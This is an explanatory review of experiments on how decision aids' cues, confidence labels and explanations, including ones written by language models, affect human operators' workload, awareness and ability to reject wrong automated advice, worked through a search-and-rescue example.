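Software can add cues when the operator misses something, rather than always showing the same level of detail. Jei and colleagues tested this with 25 people, mostly students with military training, who supervised three simulated drones protecting a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze. The screen added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if something important happened and they did not look at the relevant area within three seconds.

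Everyone did one mission with the aid and one without. Scores were significantly higher with the aid, but only among people who did the unaided mission first. Practice alone cannot easily explain this, because people who had the aid first should then have scored higher without it, and their two scores were about the same. Both the aid and practice may have helped. If each added five points, people who got the aid second would gain ten points, and people who got it first would score the same on both missions. The results also fit an aid that helps only people who already know the task. Testing separate groups with and without the aid would help settle the question.

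The aid did not significantly shorten the time people took to decide after an interruption. In interviews, 88% said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues welcome this because other studies found that conspicuous cues annoyed people, and they suggest that people may have used the cues unconsciously. People may also have seen the cues but taken them for an ordinary part of the display. Any such system could also withhold a cue from someone who needs it, because people can look straight at something without noticing it.

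Touch can reach operators who are looking elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a vibrating vest raised people's ratings of their overall awareness even with the screens off, but their ratings of how well they understood the situation rose significantly only when they had both the vest and the screens. The evidence that the vest did not raise workload is weak, because with 18 people the test had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

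Vibrations can also convey only a few distinct messages. In pilot tests, sweeping patterns worked for one hazard but confused people when several approached at once, so Wang and colleagues switched to single-point vibrations. Jei and colleagues cite other studies in which people misread where a vibration was or what it meant. For the search operator, a buzz could usefully mean "look at aircraft 3 now", but the screen would still have to show the reason.

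## What explanations do to operators' decisions

A vibration or a blinking box can draw the operator's eyes to aircraft 3, but the operator still has to decide whether to accept the aid's next recommendation. They can work out the answer themselves or look at how the aid reached it. Designers hope showing the aid's reasoning will help operators catch its mistakes. In experiments, explanations have often helped people accept good advice but have less reliably helped them refuse bad advice.

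### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

Many of these experiments grade explanations with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to a person's understanding of a machine. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the three levels. Suppose the search aid recommends marking square 14 as searched, but fog covered the square when aircraft 2 crossed it.

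| Level | What the interface shows | Example for square 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | The aid's goal, current state and proposed action | Mark square 14 as searched. Goal: cover the northern area by dusk. |
| 2. Reasons | The facts, limits and trade-offs behind the proposal | Aircraft 2 flew its whole route over the square. The image software found no boat. |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What should happen next, and how certain that is | If accepted, no aircraft will return here today. Assumes that the camera could see the water. |

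If the interface shows only the goal, the operator has to remember the fog unprompted. If it shows the reasons, a careful operator may notice that visibility is missing from the list. If it shows the projected outcome, the operator can read the doubtful assumption directly and see that a mistake would be hard to correct later.

Most experiments add the levels together, so "high transparency" usually means that people see all three. But Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough in an urgent situation. The model also leaves open how much detail belongs at each level, so two experiments can use the same label for very different screens.

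### Less work or more reading?

One reasonable prediction is that explanations reduce operators' workload. An operator who sees only the recommendation "mark square 14 as searched" has to open the camera picture, check the route and guess what the aid took into account. A list of reasons spares them some of this work.

The other prediction is that explanations add reading to a full schedule. The operator has to read an explanation for every recommendation, but only ten of the 200 recommendations in a shift are wrong. The other 190 explanations mostly confirm advice the operator could have accepted without reading them.

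Because recommendations queue for the operator's attention, small differences in the time spent on each one can greatly change the average wait. For an operator who spends 100 seconds on each recommendation, the wait is just under four minutes. An explanation that saves ten seconds per recommendation cuts it to two and a half minutes, and one that adds ten seconds raises it to about six.

Neither prediction is about whether the decisions are right. An explanation could save time by making the advice easier to check, or by persuading the operator not to check it. To tell these apart, researchers have to count hits and correct rejections separately.

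### Students choosing vehicles

Early results were encouraging. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, an aid recommended one of two plans for sending out uncrewed vehicles, and people chose between them. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the aid's reasons accepted 87% of its correct recommendations, 11 percentage points more than people who saw only the plan. Adding notes about uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed, raised the figure only to 89%.

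Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger experiment with a similar task. They gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, the aid recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, on how much each mattered for the mission, and on conditions along the route, such as rain. The aid was right 75% of the time, and the students knew it could be wrong.

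For half the missions, students saw only how the aid had ranked the three criteria. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each criterion, a graph of its scores, and symbols for the conditions included in its calculations. If the aid had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful student could find the error.

| | Brief explanation | Fuller explanation |
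|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, as students rated it from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Here, explanations saved work, although the savings were small.

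The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from students accepting more of the right recommendations. Out of 100 missions, 75 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong, so students made about 82.5 correct decisions with the brief explanation and 86.5 with the fuller one. Of those four extra correct decisions, 3.75 came from accepting right recommendations and 0.25 from rejecting wrong ones.

The students had also completed 20 practice missions without the aid, choosing the right vehicle 83% of the time in about 14 seconds. With the brief explanation, they were faster than they had been alone but no more accurate, despite the extra practice.

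If the search operator accepted and rejected advice at the students' rates, the fuller explanation would reduce needless refusals from about 27 to 17 a shift. Wrong acceptances would fall only from 2.8 to 2.7 a shift, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in the experiment. The operator's rate of wrong acceptances could well be higher than the students', because the search aid is right more often than theirs was.

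### How sensitivity can rise without better rejections

It may seem odd that the students became better at telling right advice from wrong but hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice. Rearranging the formulas for sensitivity and bias shows how this can happen:

z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c

z(correct-rejection rate) = d′/2 + c

Higher sensitivity raises both rates. A more negative c, which means a stronger lean towards agreeing, raises the hit rate but lowers the correct-rejection rate. With the fuller explanation, d′/2 rose by 0.17 and c fell by 0.14. For right advice, the two changes add up to a gain of 0.31. For wrong advice, they nearly cancel out, leaving a gain of 0.03. If the students' bias had stayed at −0.25, the formula predicts that they would have rejected about 80% of the wrong recommendations, not 75%. (The formula gives slightly higher percentages than the table because it starts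 from average values of d′ and c.)

Leaning further towards yes was reasonable by the standards of the experiment. When three recommendations in four are right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best value of c for someone with a sensitivity of 2.15 is about −0.5, and the students' bias moved towards that value. But a bias of −0.39 is best only when a wrong acceptance is about 1.3 times as bad as a needless refusal. In the search, that ratio seems much higher, so the shift that improved the students' scores could do harm.

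### Do explanations ever improve rejections?

Other experiments disagree about whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Two earlier ones from the same research group at the University of Western Australia also found that explanations helped people accept right advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller explanation made people more inclined to agree, less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong. By contrast, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment in which people improved at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and a similar one that replicated the result.

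Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice may depend on how often they expect the aid to be wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told people before each set of decisions how reliable the aid would be. Fuller explanation helped them reject wrong advice when the aid was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. The researchers suspect that people didn't examine the explanation closely when they expected the advice to be right. The search operator's aid is usually right, so fuller explanation may not help the operator catch its errors.

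Fuller explanation doesn't always improve overall accuracy either. Tatasciore and colleagues ran the vehicle task again in 2025, mainly to test whether people should choose how much explanation they see. This time, fuller explanation made decisions faster but no more accurate. When they pooled this study with their group's earlier experiments on the same task, they still found improvements in accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The pooled result is more reliable than that of any single experiment, but it applies only to this task.

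### Labels that show the aid's confidence

A shorter alternative to giving reasons is to show how confident the aid is. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw a confidence label with each recommendation. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident", but only 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also took longer over the less confident advice, averaging 12.0 seconds against 10.3. But students with labels did no better on any measure than students without them. The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice, but didn't improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Each label appeared on half the missions, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

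Students could have scored higher by trusting the labels more. They made the correct decision on about 88% of the "highly confident" recommendations, while accepting all of them without looking would have scored 90%. But they would then also have accepted every error the aid had labeled "highly confident". Designers could encourage this policy if they care mainly about total accuracy, but should not if they are worried about a rare disaster.

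Confidence information did help pilots in an earlier study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006). The pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight, and those who could see its confidence change were less prone to automation bias. However, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it, and some pilots reported doing so. The same rule would have failed with the students' aid, because even its less confident advice was right more than half the time.

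### One fact too many for a convoy

The strongest evidence that reasons can help people reject wrong advice comes from *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a study of complacency, which here means going along with automation without checking it enough. Sixty people supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town while watching camera images for threats and answering questions from their commander. Over three missions, a software agent recommended 18 route changes. Six were wrong, and messages from the commander contained the information needed to see why.

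Each group of 20 people saw a different version of the recommendations.

| What the agent showed | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| The recommended change of route | 3.25 (54%) |
| The same, with a reason such as "dense fog" | 1.14 (19%) |
| The same, with the reason and the age of the report behind it | 2.65 (44%) |

The reason probably helped because people could see from it which fact to check. Someone who reads "dense fog" and has just seen a message that the fog has cleared can reject the detour. Without the reason, they have to work out which of several map symbols and messages matter to the recommendation.

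Adding the report's age undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation ambiguous, and that ambiguity encourages people to defer to the agent. A report might be one hour old or six, but people had no clear way to judge whether it was too old.

This result counts against showing the age of information on the search map, but the search case differs because the operator can use the age. The longer ago the camera saw a square, the more time the boat has had to drift into it. Showing the age may help operators who know how to act on it and confuse those who don't, but Wright and colleagues did not test this.

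In a second experiment, where people also received information about the alternative route, reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The report's age still seemed to encourage complacency. Reasons may therefore be most useful to people who have little other information to judge the advice by.

The convoy task was less demanding than it sounds because the simulation paused once people acknowledged a recommendation and stayed paused until they had decided. Reading the reason therefore took no time away from watching for threats, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much time and attention explanations take from a busy operator.

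### Army aviators with four tasks at once

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in which 24 Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flight hours, handled four tasks at once on a single screen. They switched off warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. Software could take over any of these tasks, performing at roughly 80% of a full score. It offered to take over a task when a model estimated that the aviator was overloaded, and to return it when the aviator seemed to have too little to do.

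Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two design choices. The first was whether a panel showed the aviator's estimated workload, the thresholds that triggered the automation, and some settings for adjusting it. The second was whether task handoffs between the aviator and the software were voluntary or forced. In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In a forced handoff, the software took or returned the task automatically.

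Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension and trust. They recommend hiding the panel by default and letting aviators consent to each handoff. Some of their averages support this advice more strongly than others.

| | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel visible, forced | Panel visible, voluntary |
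|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload, as aviators rated it (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The case for voluntary handoffs is fairly strong. Comprehension was clearly higher with them, whether or not the panel was visible, and so were scores on the radio task. Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the test, because one sample question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and aviators who had pressed the switch themselves would naturally remember. Perception scores were somewhat lower with voluntary handoffs.

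Vogl and colleagues also found that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task after handing it over voluntarily, which they interpret as well-judged trust. But the software made mistakes, so less watching could equally be a sign of complacency.

The evidence against the panel is less clear. Comprehension fell when the panel was visible, especially with forced handoffs. But unless the table contains an error, average scores for multitasking and projection were higher with the panel, which contradicts the written conclusions. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence for asking before a handoff, but weak evidence that the panel made the work harder.

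### Ship navigators, and the wider evidence

Professionals in another experiment benefited from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions and shallow water. They compared four levels of transparency. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

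It may have helped that, before the experiment, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they needed to know, then developed the display in workshops with five navigators. The navigators' task was to interpret what the system showed, so the result is better evidence about awareness than about whether people would reject a wrong manoeuvre. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the experiment in support of transparency, but also in warning designers to be careful with transparency where decisions are urgent.

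Reviews of the research mostly find that explanations help operators. Bhaskara's 2017 review of five studies found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but that the highest level of transparency was not always best. In one of the five, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but this improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later reviewed 17 articles and found several cases of better decisions and faster responses. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarize this literature as showing that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

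The reviews provide good evidence that explanations don't usually overwhelm people. They provide much weaker evidence that explanations prevent disasters, because average accuracy can rise from hits alone. They also combine studies that define transparency differently, from a one-line reason to a screen of graphs.

### Why the results conflict

The conflict over workload is smaller than it first appears. The students rated their workload slightly lower with fuller explanations, and the aviators' ratings barely changed. Vogl and colleagues' conclusion that workload rose rests on a combined score that includes task performance, where their printed averages contradict their text. But a difference still needs explaining, because fuller explanations made the students' decisions quicker and easier, while the panel did neither for the aviators and lowered their comprehension.

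Having several tasks is not enough to make explanations harmful. The aviators had four tasks and the students had one, so the aviators may have had no attention to spare for a panel. But the convoy supervisors also had several tasks, and reasons helped them. In a 2023 experiment, Monica Tatasciore, Vanessa Bowden and Shayne Loft gave people a second task alongside the vehicle decisions. Fuller explanation still improved accuracy without slowing decisions or raising workload, although it did not offset the harm done by the second task.

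This idea may still hold in a narrower form, in which explanations do harm mainly when another task cannot wait. The aviators' circle kept drifting while they looked at the panel, whereas the convoy simulation paused for each decision. The narrower idea is conjecture until someone tests the same explanation with and without a pause.

**Reasons for advice or the status of automation.** The students saw why the aid preferred a vehicle, while the aviators saw how busy the software estimated them to be and when it would step in. In a 2013 model that Bhaskara describes, Joseph Lyons separates what a robot shows about itself and its surroundings from what it shows about its understanding of the human. The aviators' panel partly showed the second kind of information. It could help them predict a handoff but contained nothing about the fuel or the radio.

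The equivalent for the search operator would be a message that their estimated workload is 72 and the limit is 70, when they need to know whether there was fog. This explanation fits the experiments well and is probably the most useful one for a designer. It is still conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of information within one task.

**Replacing or adding mental work.** The students' graph did arithmetic that they would otherwise have done in their heads, which would explain why they decided faster and found the work easier. Similarly, the reason given to the convoy supervisors saved them from guessing at the agent's reasoning, while the report's age gave them one more thing to consider. The aviators' panel didn't replace any of their four tasks.

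This idea might also explain why the students hardly improved at rejecting wrong advice. When the aid miscalculated, the graph displayed the wrong score as clearly as a correct one. A student who used the graph instead of working from the map would repeat the aid's error. This is also conjecture, because the published measures do not include where the students looked. An eye tracker could show whether they stopped checking the map when the graph appeared.

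Whether participants were students or professionals does not explain the conflict well. Experienced aviators might find explanations distracting because they already know how to do the job, but the navigators were also professionals, and transparency affected their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also list studies of professionals in other fields, including nuclear power, that generally favour transparency.

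Familiarity with the particular display may matter more, but that is also conjecture. The aviators had thousands of hours in real aircraft but had only just learned to use this panel. The students' session lasted two hours. After a month of shifts, a search operator might understand explanations at a glance or might have stopped reading them, and these experiments were too short to show which.

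## Choosing how much explanation to show, and when

Designers have to decide what to show before anyone has run those longer experiments. In principle, an explanation is worth showing when it prevents more harm than it causes by taking up the operator's time. A rough calculation shows which facts the decision depends on.

### Putting a price on an explanation

Suppose the search operator rejects five of the ten wrong recommendations in a shift without explanations and eight with them, and that each explanation takes eight seconds to read. Reading explanations for all 200 recommendations then takes about 27 minutes a shift and prevents three wrong acceptances, or one for every nine minutes of reading.

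Now suppose software flags 40 recommendations as doubtful, including seven of the ten wrong ones. Explaining only those 40 takes a little over five minutes. If explanations help as much as before, the operator catches about two extra errors. Explaining the other 160 would take another 21 minutes and catch about one more.

In general, an explanation is worth showing if

chance that the advice is wrong × increase in the chance of catching it × harm of missing it > cost of the reading time

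The rescue service can measure the harm of one such error as the minutes of operator attention it would give up to avoid it. A flagged recommendation has a 7/40 chance of being wrong, and the explanation raises the chance of catching the error by 0.3, so the break-even point is 8 / (0.175 × 0.3) seconds, or about two and a half minutes. For an unflagged recommendation, it is about 24 minutes. If avoiding an error is worth more than 24 minutes, the service should explain every recommendation.

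The service can also choose which recommendations to explain by how much harm a mistake would do. Most wrong recommendations only send an aircraft to a slightly worse square, but wrongly marking a square as searched could cause searchers to abandon a boat, which is worse than losing 24 minutes. If 60 of the 200 recommendations would mark a square as searched, explaining those 60 takes eight minutes, and nobody has to predict which ones are wrong.

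When other decisions are waiting, an explanation that takes eight seconds can add more than eight seconds of delay. If the operator already spends 100 seconds on each recommendation, explaining every one raises the average wait from just under four minutes to nearly five and a half. Explaining only 40 of them adds about 15 seconds.

The 0.3 is the least certain number. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments on choosing vehicles, they found that accuracy improved because people accepted more right advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice. People also became more inclined to agree. If an explanation makes an operator even slightly more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, higher stakes are a reason to remove it. A designer who wants to explain more because an error would be catastrophic therefore needs evidence that this particular explanation helps people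 reject wrong recommendations.

### When the flag is poor

Selective explanation also depends on the flag, and on what the operator does with recommendations that have none.

| What the operator sees | Reading time | Errors caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | None | 5 |
| All 200 explained | 26 min 40 s | 8 |
| 40 flagged and explained, including 7 errors | 5 min 20 s | 7.1 |
| The same, but the operator accepts everything unflagged | 5 min 20 s | 5.6 |
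| 40 flagged and explained, including 2 errors | 5 min 20 s | 5.6 |
| The same, but the operator accepts everything unflagged | 5 min 20 s | 1.6 |

Flagging 40 recommendations is no better than choosing 40 at random if they include only two of the ten errors. This does little harm if the operator keeps checking the unflagged recommendations. But if the operator treats a missing flag as approval, flagging is better than giving no explanations only if the flagged recommendations include at least seven of the ten errors.

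The calculation also assumes that people make good use of an explanation when a flag warns them to be careful. The confidence labels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which worked as a kind of flag, give little support for this assumption. When advice was labeled "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of wrong advice with the brief explanation and 75% with the fuller one. When it was labeled "highly confident", they rejected 62% and 67%. Neither difference was clearly more than chance, and both are far below the 30 percentage points in the example.

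### Letting the operator ask

Showing explanations on request should save time, because operators read them only when they want to. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with groups of 73 and 88 students, who used an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with a brief explanation, 50 with a fuller one and 50 in which they could choose. The fuller explanation appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen.

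Students chose to see more explanation on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Across both, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing. They rated the missions on which they asked for more explanation 5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others. Risk made no clear difference. They asked on 40% of high-risk missions, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus, and on 37% of low-risk ones.

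Having the choice did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of right advice with the brief explanation, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose, but they were also more inclined to agree when they had the fuller explanation or the choice. They rated their workload higher when they had to choose in the first experiment, but not in the second.

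This was a fairly weak test of choice, because the fuller explanation did not reliably improve sensitivity in these experiments even when everyone saw it. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people could request information and did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and were about as accurate. Letting people request information can therefore save time, but there is no good evidence that they request it at the right moments.

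If the search operator asked as often as the students, they would read 82 explanations in 11 minutes. The operator would catch only about one extra error, unless the requests happened to be about the incorrect recommendations. This design works particularly badly for the foggy square, because people ask for help when a decision looks hard, and marking a square as searched looks easy.

### Hurry, and reminders to be careful

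The operator may also have too little time to read the explanation they asked for. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. With 12 seconds, people used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Fuller explanation improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure, so a designer cannot use explanations to make up for a deadline that is too short. The result also doesn't justify hiding explanations from everyone in a hurry, at least when the explanation does part of the arithmetic for them, as in this group's vehicle task.

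Another option is to correct the operator rather than the display. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some people were told to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust in the aid was inappropriate. This feedback did not improve accuracy, and it did not add to the benefit of fuller explanation. One likely reason is that it did not identify the fact that needed checking. A specific reminder, such as "Was there fog over square 14?", would be more useful, but software that could generate it could also have included the fog in its recommendation.

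### Before the advice, or after the shift

An operator who sees the recommendation first may look only for reasons to agree with it. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people either decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when advice and explanation appeared together, but they liked the most effective designs least.

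Removing the recommendation altogether goes too far. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues) found that people seemed to study the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when they had one. Recommendations also made decisions faster and more accurate. For the search, a reasonable compromise is to show the camera picture for a few seconds before showing the button that marks the square as searched, although neither experiment tested this order.

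Operators can get some explanation before or after the shift, when it won't distract them from the search. Puscas recommends that training cover where a system is most vulnerable. One sentence at the morning briefing, such as "the aid does not check visibility", might help more than 200 separate explanations that never mention visibility. After the shift, the operator could review the ten wrong recommendations in 20 minutes, at two minutes each, but only if someone has identified them.

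### Explanations written by language models

Many tools for explaining AI produce charts, or lists of how much each input contributed to the result. Puscas reports that mainly machine-learning experts can understand them. A language model can write a readable paragraph instead, but it can be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which fluent text persuaded people to accept errors. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people notice a model's inconsistent answers more readily than its incorrect ones.

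In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. One kind was the reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

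| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that people got better at telling right answers from wrong only when they saw arguments for and against. By the usual measure of sensitivity, however, the full trace helped just as much. Unlike the trace, the two-sided explanation did not also make people more inclined to accept answers, which matters most when a wrong acceptance is the worse error. Even this advantage is tentative, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 54% to 47% could easily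 be chance.

People's opinions were a poor guide to which explanation to choose. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, and the trace only 57% of the time, for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards to justify the AI's answer.

The comparison between the trace and its summary is the experiment's closest test of length. People who saw the summary accepted fewer right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than people who saw the trace. On problems that people thought they could solve with more time, those with the summary were right 52% of the time, against 62% with the trace and 64% with the two-sided explanation. Busy operators are often in that position, so a short explanation is not necessarily safe. However, the summary and trace also differed in content, so these results may not be due to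 length alone.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tone of an explanation affects how often people report errors in it. They showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI model, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a deliberate error, and the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). People reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Trust in the system hardly changed with tone, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

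Whether people noticed an error depended more on the kind of error than on the tone. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped a step or a fact. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models. The search aid's reasons for square 14 have this flaw, since they leave out the fog.

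A fixed form might help more than a fluent paragraph. If every request to mark a square has a line for visibility, and the aid has to print "not checked" there when it has no reading, the operator can see that the reading is missing. In the students' task, a missing rain symbol also revealed an omission, and the students still did not reject much more wrong advice. But a printed "not checked" is easier to notice than an empty space. This would take little effort to test.

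Both reviews report that people rely less on a model when it expresses uncertainty, which helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right. If an aid wrote "perhaps" in all 200 recommendations, the operator would soon learn to ignore the word.

### What an operator can do with 87%

A number looks more precise than the word "perhaps". If the display in Puscas's example is reliable, 13 of every 100 targets it labels as 87% likely to be legitimate are not legitimate.

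An operator can use a confidence figure of 87% in three ways. They can compare it with a limit that their commanders have set. They can also weigh the harm of each possible error. On a simple calculation, attacking at 87% makes sense only if hitting a wrong target is less than 6.7 times (0.87/0.13) as bad as sparing a right one. Few people would accept that ratio if the building might be a school, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a school is civilian. Finally, the operator can use the figure to decide what to examine next, spending more time on this target than on one marked 99%.

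Finally, they can combine it with new evidence. If a new image shows something five times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one, the probability falls from 87% to 57%. But the new figure is correct only if the software had not already used the same evidence, and they cannot tell from the number whether it had.

An 87% confidence score also doesn't show where the other 13% of doubt comes from. A second picture may settle doubt caused by a blurred image, but it may not help if the software has never encountered this type of building. The software could also show 99% and still be wrong if it relied on an outdated database entry that everyone believed. Matthew Johnson, one of the experts Puscas interviewed, described such a display as an AI that "mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

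The experimental evidence is mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes work by Bartlett and McCarley, who showed people how certain an aid was as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of the three formats helped people use the advice better. Palod and colleagues cite another study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make them more accurate, because they could not tell right advice from wrong when both had the same score. But Puscas mentions studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they took over from the system.

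An operator can use a percentage to judge how carefully to look, but they also need to know where to look. "87%, newest image four years old" would take a second longer to read than "87%" but give a reviewer something to check.

### Adjusting to the operator's state

Software could also adjust how much it explains to how busy or tired the operator seems. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and proposes a system that estimates the operator's state and uses the estimate to decide what to explain and when. A wrong estimate could hide something the operator needs, as with displays that respond to gaze. Even a correct estimate that the operator is busy could lead the system to remove explanations during an emergency, when the decision aid may be least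 reliable.

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical theory of why adjustment should help. They propose that explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and drains their autonomy, meaning their sense of control over the decision. In the model, autonomy A starts at 1 and changes at an average rate of μ × A, with random fluctuations on top. The rate depends on the amount of explanation I, on a scale from 0 to 5:

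μ = 0.10 − 0.05 I − 0.01 I²

The person's sense of control, A, grows when there is little explanation (μ is positive) and declines once the amount of explanation, I, exceeds 1.53 (μ is negative). When A falls to 0.5, the person disengages, for example by no longer using the aid. People with more working memory have a lower threshold, so they take longer to disengage. One unit of time is about ten minutes, so at I = 4 the average person disengages after about 25 minutes.

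Margondai and Mouloua then simulated three policies over 100 minutes. Adjusting the explanation to the person's state gave an average decision quality of 7.8, against 6.4 for maximum explanation and 4.1 for none. Of the simulated people, 47% disengaged under the adjusted policy, 96% under maximum explanation and 10% under none.

These people were all simulated using the theory's own equations, so the results' agreement with its predictions checks the mathematics, not the psychology. Margondai and Mouloua also chose the coefficients to reproduce a pattern in which moderate explanation works best, so finding that pattern in the output is not evidence for it. Some of their printed numbers also conflict. They report that decision quality peaks at I = 2, but their formula for quality, with the values they give, peaks at about 3.5. They say experiments with people are under way.

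The existing human data do not clearly support the theory. In the second of the 2025 experiments on choice, students with the fuller explanation were better at telling right advice from wrong in the last block of 50 missions, but not in the first. If explanations steadily drained people, the benefit should have shrunk. But the students were still learning the task and had breaks, and nobody measured their sense of control, so the result does not refute the theory. The idea that explanations tire people remains plausible, but the 25-minute figure should not appear in design rules.

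Until there is better evidence, the rescue service could use a simpler arrangement that does not depend on inferring the operator's mental state. Every recommendation would include one line stating its most doubtful assumption. The full reasons would open automatically when the aid proposes to mark a square as searched, and the operator could ask for them otherwise. If the line takes two seconds to read and the full reasons take eight, the operator would spend about 13 minutes a shift reading them, not counting any full reasons opened on request. The service could shorten the full reasons at busy times but would never remove the line.

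### Who takes the blame

More explanation can also change who is responsible when something goes wrong. Puscas describes a hypothetical weapon that is fully transparent and explainable. If the screen showed everything, the operator who approved an error could bear all the blame for it, since nobody can hold the software accountable. Puscas considers this a disproportionate burden.

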